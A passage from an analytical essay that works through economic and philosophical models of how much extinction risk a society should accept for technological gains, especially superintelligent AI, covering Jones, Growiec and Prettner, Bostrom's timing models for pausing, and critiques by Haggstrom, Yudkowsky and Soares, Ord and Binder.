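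Poverty affects the decision more. Jones notes that Americans consume about 50 times as much as people in the poorest countries, who live little better than most people in history did. At one-fiftieth of American consumption, or $800 a year, log utility gives a v of 6 − log 50, which is about 2.1. Suppose this society can have 10% growth at an extinction risk of 2% a year. The rich society should refuse this gamble from the start, but the poor one should continue until v reaches 5. That would take 29 years, with a 44% chance of extinction during that time, and would raise consumption to a little over a third of the American level. The poor society should refuse from the start only if the risk is above 4.8% a year.

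Under the rule, both societies should stop at the same standard of living, because that standard depends on g/δ and not on where they start. At a risk of 1% a year, it is 55 times present American consumption. The rich society reaches it in 40 years, while the poor one takes 79 years and accepts a total risk of 55%.

The growth doesn't have to be fast either, because the rule depends only on the ratio of g to δ. If we ignore how long people have to wait for the benefits, as the first model does, a society growing at 2% a year could accept a risk of one-third of 1% a year all the way from $800 to the present American level. That would take about 196 years and carry a total risk of 48%.

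SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a Stanford article about the work, quotes Jones saying that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to the poor than to the rich. That is true, but under log utility it is only half of the explanation, because a 10% rise in consumption adds the same welfare to a rich life as to a poor one. The poor society also accepts more risk because each of its members has less to lose, with a welfare of 2.1 a year compared with 6 for an American. The argument for gambling therefore depends on the assumption that a year of a poor person's life contains about a third as much good as a year of an American's.

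Log utility puts the break-even risk for reaching today's American living standards at 1 − 2.1/6, or 65%. Many people would dispute that, and the satisfaction surveys, which imply a break-even risk of only 32%, give them some support. The two methods' results differ by a factor of two, and neither method accounts for population size.

### Where the American figures stop working

For higher values of γ, the calculation gives meaningless results for a poor society. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is zero at one-seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, the formula implies that life is worse than death. The villager on $800 has a utility of −43, and the break-even risk for reaching American living standards is 817%. Taken literally, this means the society should prefer certain extinction to staying as it is.

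The trouble starts well above that level. The economist Sherwin Rosen pointed out in 1988 that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, because a person who loses the year loses the consumption with it. If γ is 2, v falls below 1 at two-sevenths of the American average, or about $11,400. If γ is 3, the threshold is about $19,200, and many Americans would fall below it.

Jones fitted his curve at a single point, the average American, to study choices that rich countries face, so his data don't test its shape at one-fiftieth of that income. We could instead fix the lower end by supposing that life stops being worth living at $400 a year, half of what the villagers have. With a γ of 2, the villagers are then halfway from there to the curve's upper limit, and unlimited consumption is worth a 50% risk. But the same curve makes a year of an American's life worth 99 years of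 consumption, or about $4 million, which is 16 times the usual figure.

A γ of about 1.1 fits both the $400 and the $250,000, and puts the break-even risk for reaching American living standards at about 82%. Even under log utility, lowering v(1) from 6 to 4.5 cuts the villagers' welfare from 2.1 to 0.55 and raises the break-even risk from 65% to 88%. So if American valuations of life are at all informative about villagers, a low-technology society should accept a large risk. But the exact figure depends heavily on the living standard at which life stops being worth living, the same uncertainty that affected the totals for whole populations.

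The choice of zero point also explains why other economists get far lower figures from almost the same model. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5, which they regard as realistic, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, compared with 45% under log utility.

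Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people begin with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life is worth nothing. Someone who spends $47,000 a year would have to be reduced to $1 a year before death was no worse. On that scale, and with a γ of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's value of 6, with everything else the same, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Evidence for rich countries supports Jones's value, so about 16% is the better figure for the choice Growiec and Prettner had in mind.

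They also find that, with the same settings, the AI would be worth having even if extinction were certain, as long as it came no sooner than 196 years from now. This is the previous result in another form, because at a 3% discount rate everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the value of a constant future. Without discounting, as in the standing example, certain extinction after two centuries would eliminate almost all of the future's value. If the risk instead keeps rising as people get richer, they find that with a γ of 1.5 society should practically never accept the AI.

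Bounded utility is a strong argument for caution only if the upper limit stays fixed, and new products may raise it. Tom Houlden, who extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), credits this argument to Philip Trammell. A person with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought an antibiotic. If new products do raise the limit, measuring progress as more and more of the same goods understates what a static society gives up. For example, if γ is 2 and the limit rises from 7 to 14, the break-even risk for unlimited consumption rises from 14.3% to 57% for a static society at the American level.

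### Paying to lower the risk

So far the danger has been fixed, and a society could only accept or refuse it, but Houlden lets it change. He first adds 2% growth in the years when the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1, 10% growth when the AI is on, and a 1% risk a year, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. When γ is 2 or 3, society should no longer use the AI at all. This correction does not apply to a low-technology society, which has no such growth.

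Houlden then considers a pause during which researchers make the AI safer. In his calculations, a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk by 5% or 10% usually did more harm than good, since it delayed the benefits. He at first found that the best length of pause was zero unless γ was close to 1. In August 2025 he reported that his code had missed the true optimum, and that pausing is best in more cases than he had found. A rough check supports him. With a γ of 2, a 2% discount rate, 30% growth under AI and a risk that starts at 1% a year and falls by about a fifth with each year of waiting, the future is worth about 325 if society never uses the AI, 329 if it starts at once and 334 if it waits 20 years.

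Safety also costs money, and Jones's 2025 paper asks how much a society should spend on it. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to the average American, which is more than a year's national income per person. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01. With a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, this gives spending of 1.8% of national income.

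His fuller model gives larger numbers. Suppose the risk is 1% over the next decade, half of it is avoidable, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. The country should then spend 15.8% of its income on safety every year for the decade. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best amount to spend averages above 8%, although it is zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a death risk of about 0.3%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides from October 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American income, easy to justify.

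This calculation gives no weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from standard cost-benefit analysis. They add that democratic governments cannot base their policy on arguments about the far future, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

Growiec and Prettner estimate a far higher willingness to pay than Jones does. Under log utility and 30% growth, they calculate that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%, so where zero utility is set matters little here. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Growiec and Prettner calculate what complete safety would be worth, while Jones calculates how much to spend when each extra dollar buys less safety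 than the one before.

Poor societies should spend a smaller share on safety, for the same reason that they should accept more risk. If a year of a villager's life is worth 2.1 years of consumption instead of 6, Jones's cautious estimate of 1.8% falls to about 0.6%. By this calculation, a society leaving the low-technology state would have little reason to pay for protection against the first dangers it faced.

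### One extinction or many separate deaths

In all of Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as 10% of people certainly dying, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. This objection matters most for his results on longer lives, where a lower risk of dying from cancer offsets a higher risk of dying with everyone else.

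*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains how the risk of individual death might differ from the risk of extinction. Let m be each person's yearly chance of dying from causes other than human extinction, and M the yearly chance that humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about their own life discounts the future at roughly m + M and has no reason to distinguish the two risks. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts it at roughly m + M − b, where b is the birth rate. If births replace deaths, b and m cancel and only M remains, because from the family's point of view children can make up for individual deaths, but nothing can make up for extinction.

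The two people therefore react very differently to the same rise in M. Suppose m is 1% and M rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.1% to 1.2%, which lowers the value of a constant future by about 8%. For the person who cares about a family of stable size, the rate doubles, which halves the value of that future.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that people who recognize a high risk of extinction become less patient, so they have less reason to invest in anything with delayed benefits, including preventing extinction. Thorstad similarly argues, in criticizing the time of perils, that a future likely to be short is worth less effort to save. But the conclusion is weaker when the danger is a single step that a society can refuse, because refusing requires no upfront sacrifice and the benefit of staying alive begins at once.

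The worse extinction is than the separate deaths, the lower the cutoffs should be. If the end of humanity is a further loss as large as everything success would have brought, extinction is twice as bad as the separate deaths. X in the break-even formula is then −H, and every break-even risk halves. Jones's 29% for faster growth and longer lives becomes 14.5%, and his 4.9% for faster growth alone becomes about 2.4%. For the society on $800 a year with log utility, the risk worth taking to live as Americans do now falls from 65% to about 33%.

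## Calculating the risk worth taking for people now alive

Someone who holds the person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, has no reason to halve those figures. For them, extinction is bad because it kills everyone living, and the generations that would have followed lose nothing by never being born. The view is appealing because a person who is never conceived doesn't exist to miss anything.

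If only people now alive count, most of the quantities in the running example become irrelevant. The million years no longer matter because nobody now alive will see more than a few decades of them, and the 20-fold growth in population doesn't matter because the extra 9.5 billion people do not exist yet. The break-even risk depends only on how many years living people can expect and how good those years will be. If success raised their welfare from 1 to 5 a year and left their lifespans unchanged, the break-even risk would be 80%. If success also doubled their remaining years, the break-even risk would be 90%.

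### Surgery for a fatal condition

The fullest calculation of this kind is in Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom compares building it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates, and they may have only months to live. Surgery could kill them or give them many more years in better health. Some warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

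His test needs four numbers. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying now, and m1 the yearly chance after a success. If the yearly chance stays constant at m, remaining life expectancy is 1/m years. Let q0 and q1 be quality weights, which measure how good a year of life is before and after. Refusing the gamble is then worth q0/m0. Accepting it, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Accepting is better when

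x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

This is the break-even formula again, with L equal to q0/m0 and H equal to q1/m1.

Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result to 40 remaining years. The current death rate, m0, is therefore 1/40, or 2.5% a year. He assumes that after a success, medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If those years are as good as years now, the highest risk worth taking is the 97% from the first section, or 33% if success adds only 20 years. The table also includes cases where success makes life better.

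| Quality of a year after success | 60 years left after success | 1,400 years left after success |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 33% | 97% |
| Twice as good | 67% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93% | 99.7% |

The break-even risk would still be 90% if the extravagant-looking figure of 1,400 years were cut to 400. It depends more on how many people get the treatment, and the formula assumes that everyone does. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the break-even risk would be 25%.

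The formula also treats every failure as a quick death. If one failure in ten instead left everyone in servitude for 1,400 years, and each of those years were as bad as a year after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall to 88%.

### What ordinary medicine could justify

The same test applies to gains that have already happened. In the hunter-gatherer groups that Gurven and Kaplan studied, life expectancy at birth ranged from 21 to 37 years. The world average is now about 73. For a newborn forager, then, modern life expectancy would be worth a 49% to 71% risk of immediate death, without counting any improvement in quality of life.

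Adults had much less to gain than newborns. A forager of 45 could expect to live about 20 more years. Someone of 45 today can expect at least 28 more, since the average lifespan of 73 includes people who died before 45. On those figures, the break-even risk is at least 29%. This is lower than the newborn's because a 45-year-old has already survived childhood.

Both calculations assume that the medicine arrives at once, but nobody alive in the 1750s lived to see an antibiotic. Benefits or catastrophes that arrive two centuries later make almost no difference to the people who start the progress. The person-affecting view therefore gives a society of farmers very little guidance about slowly developing modern technology. It gives firm answers only when the benefits and the danger both fall within a lifetime, which is why superintelligence suits it so well as an example.

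### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p0 and that safety research removes a fixed share of what is left each year. Written as a continuous rate, r, the risk after t years is p0e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years, if society goes ahead at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1.

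The first part is the years lived while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the long life that follows. E(t) is highest when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

If the risk is already below that level, society should go ahead immediately. The table applies his formula to several starting risks.

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
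|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | go now | go now | go now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | go now | go now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | go now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Risk at which to go ahead | 69% | 32% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

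Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor launching early. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 1% a year, it is still 45% after ten years, by which time about 22% of the people the technology was meant to save have died of other causes. If it falls by 90% a year, it reaches 1% within 20 months, and waiting longer can reduce it very little. A long wait is best at rates between these extremes, where safety research takes years but lowers the risk enough to justify the deaths in the meantime.

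With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, waiting nearly nine years raises life expectancy from 700 years to 774. One person in five dies during the wait, and the risk at launch is still 32%.

### Discounting, better lives and fear of losing everything

Bostrom then drops some of these simplifications. The table uses the same case, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and adds each change to the previous ones. The last column applies his assumptions to the choice between going ahead now and never going ahead.

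| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9 years | 32% | 97% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15 years | 23% | 44% |
| Life after success twice as good | 6 years | 37% | 72% |
| Extra years worth less and less | 9 years | 31% | 61% |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the longer span is worth less than twice the shorter one. Bostrom is right that discounting rarely produces very long delays, but it more than halves the risk worth taking when the alternative is to refuse for good. The 97% figure applies only if people value their 900th year as much as their next one.

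The better life would be after a success, the earlier a society should take the gamble, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, a society in this case should wait whenever the risk was above 52%, because waiting would improve its chance of reaching it. When the difference in quality is large, impatience can also favour an earlier gamble instead of a later one, because impatient people dislike waiting for the good years to begin.

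The last row assumes that extra years lose value as a life gets longer. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. He uses the same kind of curve as Jones does for consumption, with years of life in place of money and a γ of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. This makes people only slightly more cautious. They would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which is close to the coin flip that most people refuse. If someone would accept no more than 10% for that doubling, and the same kind of curve holds for much longer lives, they would risk about 42% for 1,400 years, even with no discounting. This is still a large risk, but it is less than half of 97%.

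### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory. Once it exists, they can examine it, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a return to the old pace, and finally very slow progress when only the hardest problems remain.

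If the risk is 20% when the system is ready and then falls by only 5% a year, society should launch at once. If it instead falls at a rate of 90% a year for six months and 50% a year after that, the best plan is to wait about 17 months, by which time the risk is down to 3.4%. Roughly 3.5% of people die during the pause, but life expectancy rises from 1,120 years to about 1,307. Waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved.

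A year of research improves safety more with the finished system than without it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to speed up the early stage and use some of the time saved for a pause at the end. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The pause usually lasts months or a few years.

Testing the system can work better than fixing a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's model, the builders do not know how dangerous their system is. They consider seven levels of risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%, to be equally likely. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk. If the builders ran one test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. They test again each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, launching early if the system keeps passing and holding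 back if it keeps failing. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they can identify a very dangerous system, which helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The length of the pause also depends on what else changes in the meantime. If nearly finished AI makes weapons easier to build, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. If a treatment for aging arrives first, far fewer people die during the wait. Bostrom imagines that the rate of age-related decline is about to drop by 90%. Society could then wait 50 years for the AI risk to shrink, with fewer deaths than in a ten-year wait today.

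He also warns that a badly managed pause could be worse than none. Research might move to less careful countries or into military programs, or computing power might accumulate and make the eventual advance more sudden. A short moratorium might become permanent. He is less worried about a leading developer that slows down by itself, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

### Whose life expectancy

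The number of years people have left varies widely around the average of 40. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone with 10 years left should want to go ahead immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. So Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable.

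Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this makes the best date earlier, because the worst off tend to gain the most from haste. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

It is harder to settle whether the old count as badly off. They have little time left, but they have already had many years that a child may never get. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug that would let them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim. Comparing whole lifespans is more plausible, and it again favors haste, because in rich countries people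 around 80 can expect the shortest lifespans. They were born too early to gain from future medicine and have not yet outlived the average by much.

The result reverses under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living long past it adds little. A 30-year-old could then lose 40 valuable years and gain hardly any, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If people value even those years so highly, healthy ones should be worth at least as much. His argument is persuasive about the years just after 70, but it offers little evidence on whether reaching 1,000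 would matter as much as reaching 100.

### Killing most people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic based an objection on this, using a hypothetical procedure that lets 3% of humanity live for 1,400 years and kills the other 97% today. If chance decides who survives, each person's life expectancy is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Someone who would accept a 97% risk of extinction for the sake of life expectancy should accept this procedure too, though most people would call it mass murder. Anyone who cares even a little about the future should prefer the procedure to the extinction risk, because about 240 million survivors could have children.

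Bostrom replied in that discussion that going ahead raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, but that he had not called such a risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. The killing would also create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

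The first reply is fair, but it does not solve the problem, because the later models have the same structure. In the nine-year case, society launches with a 32% risk remaining. The matching deal kills about a third of humanity so that the rest can live for centuries, which is still horrifying. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die has some force, but people who launch a system they believe may kill everyone are doing more than allowing deaths. The objection shows that life expectancy should not be the only test of a policy, but it can still be one consideration among several, as it is for a surgeon whose patient has agreed to the operation.

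### What living people want

People now alive care about more than how long they live. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people prefer. He suggests that an ordinary person, if asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would probably question the questioner's sanity. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a later section discusses.

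Bostrom considers people's concern for others but, as Haggstrom notes, only for others who are already alive. A grandmother might prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Many people also want humanity to continue after them, but the person-affecting view, as Bostrom applies it, gives that wish no weight. His calculation would include no loss if everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived out a happy life.

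Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait. Suppose people in the nine-year case would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make survival more likely. They could then wait about 22 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 32% to 16%, and their life expectancy would still be nearly 700 years. They can wait this long because, near the best date, extra delay reduces each person's life expectancy only slightly.

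The same reasoning applies to people in the past. A villager in 1800 with 30 years left to live would have had an even stronger reason than Bostrom's average person to accept a 97% risk of extinction for a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life. If that generation had been offered the gamble and taken it, very probably nobody would be alive now. Few people today would think the villagers were entitled to take it.

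In the online discussion, Bostrom said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it might be part of a better theory. In the paper, he leaves the interests of future generations for later work and states that his models alone do not imply any particular policy. In earlier work, described in a later section, he counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion.

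Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom could say that he was only working out what follows from an assumption. The charge is partly fair. The paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, makes the restriction clear, and philosophers often work out what follows from views they do not hold. But Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that it is appropriate only if future people do not count, since a patient's death in surgery does not prevent all future generations from existing, as human extinction would.

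### Whether it is now or never

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which they expect to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. At a risk of 99%, Bostrom's simple test supports them, since going ahead would leave people with 14 expected years instead of 40. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the choice itself, calling "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want humanity to take the time to do so safely.

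Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the sick and dying have better options in the meantime. Researchers have only begun to explore gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and specialized AI could speed up that work without being able to take over the world. People who would die too soon could have their brains preserved, because an AI able to stop aging could almost certainly revive someone from a well-preserved brain. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for a cure.

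The charge of a false choice applies to Bostrom's first test but not to his timing models, which are about how long to wait. The other treatments are a more serious challenge. In his main results, he assumes that people keep dying at today's rate until the launch. He examines a medical breakthrough separately, without estimating how likely one is. In the online discussion, he agreed that progress in medicine or brain preservation would justify a longer wait. But he doubted that either would help much soon, because research on aging has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for preservation, even though existing methods may already be good enough.

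If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, going ahead immediately would still be better than never going ahead, as long as the risk was below 93%. But if the risk started at 50% and fell by 5% a year, the best wait would grow from 9 years to 23, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 15%. If medicine alone could provide the full 1,400 years, going ahead would give people now alive no extra years, and only a better quality of life could justify any risk.

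## Telling a permanent halt from a delay

Waiting is bad for people now alive because many of them die before the benefits arrive. It is much less bad on the total view, which counts everyone who will ever live, because new people are born as others die and the good future still comes, only later. If the society never goes ahead, that future never comes. The total view therefore supports opposite conclusions about a permanent halt and a delay, and using an argument against one as an argument against the other is a serious mistake.

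In the running example, the break-even risk is 99% if the only alternative is a million years in the villages, so a gamble with a 20% risk is easily worth taking. Suppose instead that the society can wait 10,000 years and then go ahead, and that humanity's future ends after the same million years either way. Waiting replaces 10,000 years of success with village life, which lowers the value of success by 4.95 × 10¹⁴, or about 1% of H. Going ahead now at a 20% risk is worth 4 × 10¹⁶. Waiting is worth more if it reduces the risk to 19.2%, a cut of only 0.8 percentage points.

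| Length of the wait | Cut in a 20% risk that makes the wait worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00008 percentage points |
| 100 years | 0.008 percentage points |
| 1,000 years | 0.08 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 0.8 percentage points |
| 100,000 years | 8.8 percentage points |

If waiting could remove the whole risk, the society should be willing to wait about 200,000 years. These figures leave out any risk to the villages themselves. With a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the villagers have a 1.1% chance of dying out during a 10,000-year wait. The cut in risk needed to justify that wait then rises from 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, which is still small for such a long wait.

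### Permanent stagnation and maxipok

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom defines permanent stagnation as humanity never reaching technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity could suffer an unrecovered collapse, losing most of its present abilities and never regaining them. It could plateau, perhaps somewhat above today's level, because a stable world government blocks new technology. Or it could go through recurrent collapse, repeatedly falling and recovering until it dies out. A society that stays in its villages by choice is closest to a plateau, though at a far lower level than Bostrom had in mind.

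He puts stagnation in the same category as extinction because he compares both with what a mature civilization could do. His lower bound for biological human life in the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life, while a million years of villages would contain 5 × 10¹⁴. On that scale, the villages are worth practically nothing, as is extinction, so any risk of extinction short of near-certainty is worth taking to escape the villages. A stagnant humanity might also be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

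Bostrom turns this into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Because his definition of catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, a society that stays in the villages forever has no chance of an OK outcome, and any gamble that might succeed is better. If the society can choose when to gamble, it should pick the date with the best chance of eventual success, however distant. Maxipok therefore treats a permanent halt as a complete failure but counts a delay against the society only if it lowers the chance of success. Bostrom does not present it as an absolute principle.

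*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, argues against the Maxipok rule. The rule works well if nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and badly if many lie in between. In the standing example, L is a hundredth of H, so the village future is close to worthless. But for someone who cares how well people live and not how many there are, it is worth a fifth as much as success, or about two-thirds if the satisfaction surveys are a fair guide, so counting it as a catastrophe would be a large error.

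### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the best-known argument for patience, begins by estimating what humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. With simulated minds in place of biological people, the figure is about 10²⁹. At first this looks like an argument for haste, because speeding up technology by even one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

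But galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last years or decades. Suppose the good future would last a billion years and stay equally valuable throughout. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million years and concludes that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should care about safety before speed. The same calculation gives 10,000 years for the million-year future in the standing example.

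This comparison depends only on the length of the future, not on the number of lives lost per second, because a larger population increases the loss from each year of delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. The longer the future, the stronger the case for waiting.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also anticipated his 2026 results on timing. He wrote that someone who counts only existing people has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first, and should therefore put more weight on speed. He reaches different answers in the two papers because he counts different people in each, not because he has reversed his position on delay.

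### Whether the end moves too

A 10,000-year delay takes away 10,000 years of success only if humanity ends on a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, wealth, institutions and morals all one year ahead of where they would have been.

If humanity's end has a fixed date, set for example by the Sun burning out or an asteroid hitting, then speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at the present level with a year at the final level. That is a good exchange if life has improved in the meantime. But progress may itself bring about the end, for example by leading to a weapon that nobody survives. In that case the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year at its present level and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early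 track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener gets to the best music sooner but hears one song fewer.

Let v₀ be the value of a year now and v₁ the value of a year at the end. In the algebra of Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, bringing progress forward by a short time t changes the value of the future by about

(v₁ − v₀) × t if the end date is fixed, and −v₀ × t if the end moves forward too.

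Whether a delay raises or lowers total value depends on whether the end date is fixed. In the standing example, a year of village life has value v₀ = 5 × 10⁸ and a year of the successful society has value v₁ = 5 × 10¹⁰. If the end date is fixed, each year of delay lowers the total by 4.95 × 10¹⁰, because a village year replaces a year of the successful society. If the end date moves back with the delay, each year of delay raises the total by 5 × 10⁸, because the villagers get an extra year and the successful society still gets its full million years.

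If the society is unsure which case it is in, and the date does not affect the danger of the step itself, it should favor an earlier date as long as the probability of a moving end is below 1 − v₀/v₁, which is 99% here. The threshold would be 50% for a society already living half as well as it ever will. Other things being equal, a poor society therefore has good reason to prefer an earlier date, and much more reason than a rich one.

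Neither expression contains the length of the future. A year's delay removes at most one year of success, whether that success would last a million years or a billion.

Ord allows an exception when moving ahead by a year skips some of the danger humanity would otherwise have faced in that year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed in an already dangerous world depends on this exception. Ord's conclusion also covers only whether progress comes sooner or later. He notes that it does not directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis, so someone can think that faster progress is harmful and that a permanent halt would be much worse.

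### When to stop waiting

Even a patient society needs to know when to go ahead. Binder's model compares the danger of going ahead with the danger of waiting. According to Bostrom's summary of the result, the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Suppose the step has an 80% chance of success today and would have an 80.8% chance next year, a proportional improvement of 1%. The society should wait only if the chance of extinction from other causes during the year is below 1%. As the chance of success approaches 100%, further improvements get smaller, and eventually even a slight background hazard exceeds them.

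If the danger of the step shrinks at a steady rate r and the background hazard is h, the society should go ahead once the danger has fallen to

h / (h + r).

| Background hazard per year | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (villages facing only natural dangers) | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the Stern Review's assumption) | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% |

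Villagers who face a 20% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait about 740 years under this rule. Binder counts only the chance of success, not the time lost by waiting. If humanity will end on a fixed date a million years away, each year of waiting also uses up a millionth of the future, a loss about as large as the one from the natural hazard. Counting both losses shortens the wait to about 680 years.

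The formula is nearly the same as the one for people now alive, except that h is the chance that everyone dies rather than each person's own chance of dying. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the people now alive in Bostrom's analysis should wait nine years and accept a 32% risk. On the total view, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 64 years and the risk at launch is about 2%. Four in five of the people alive at the start would die during the wait.

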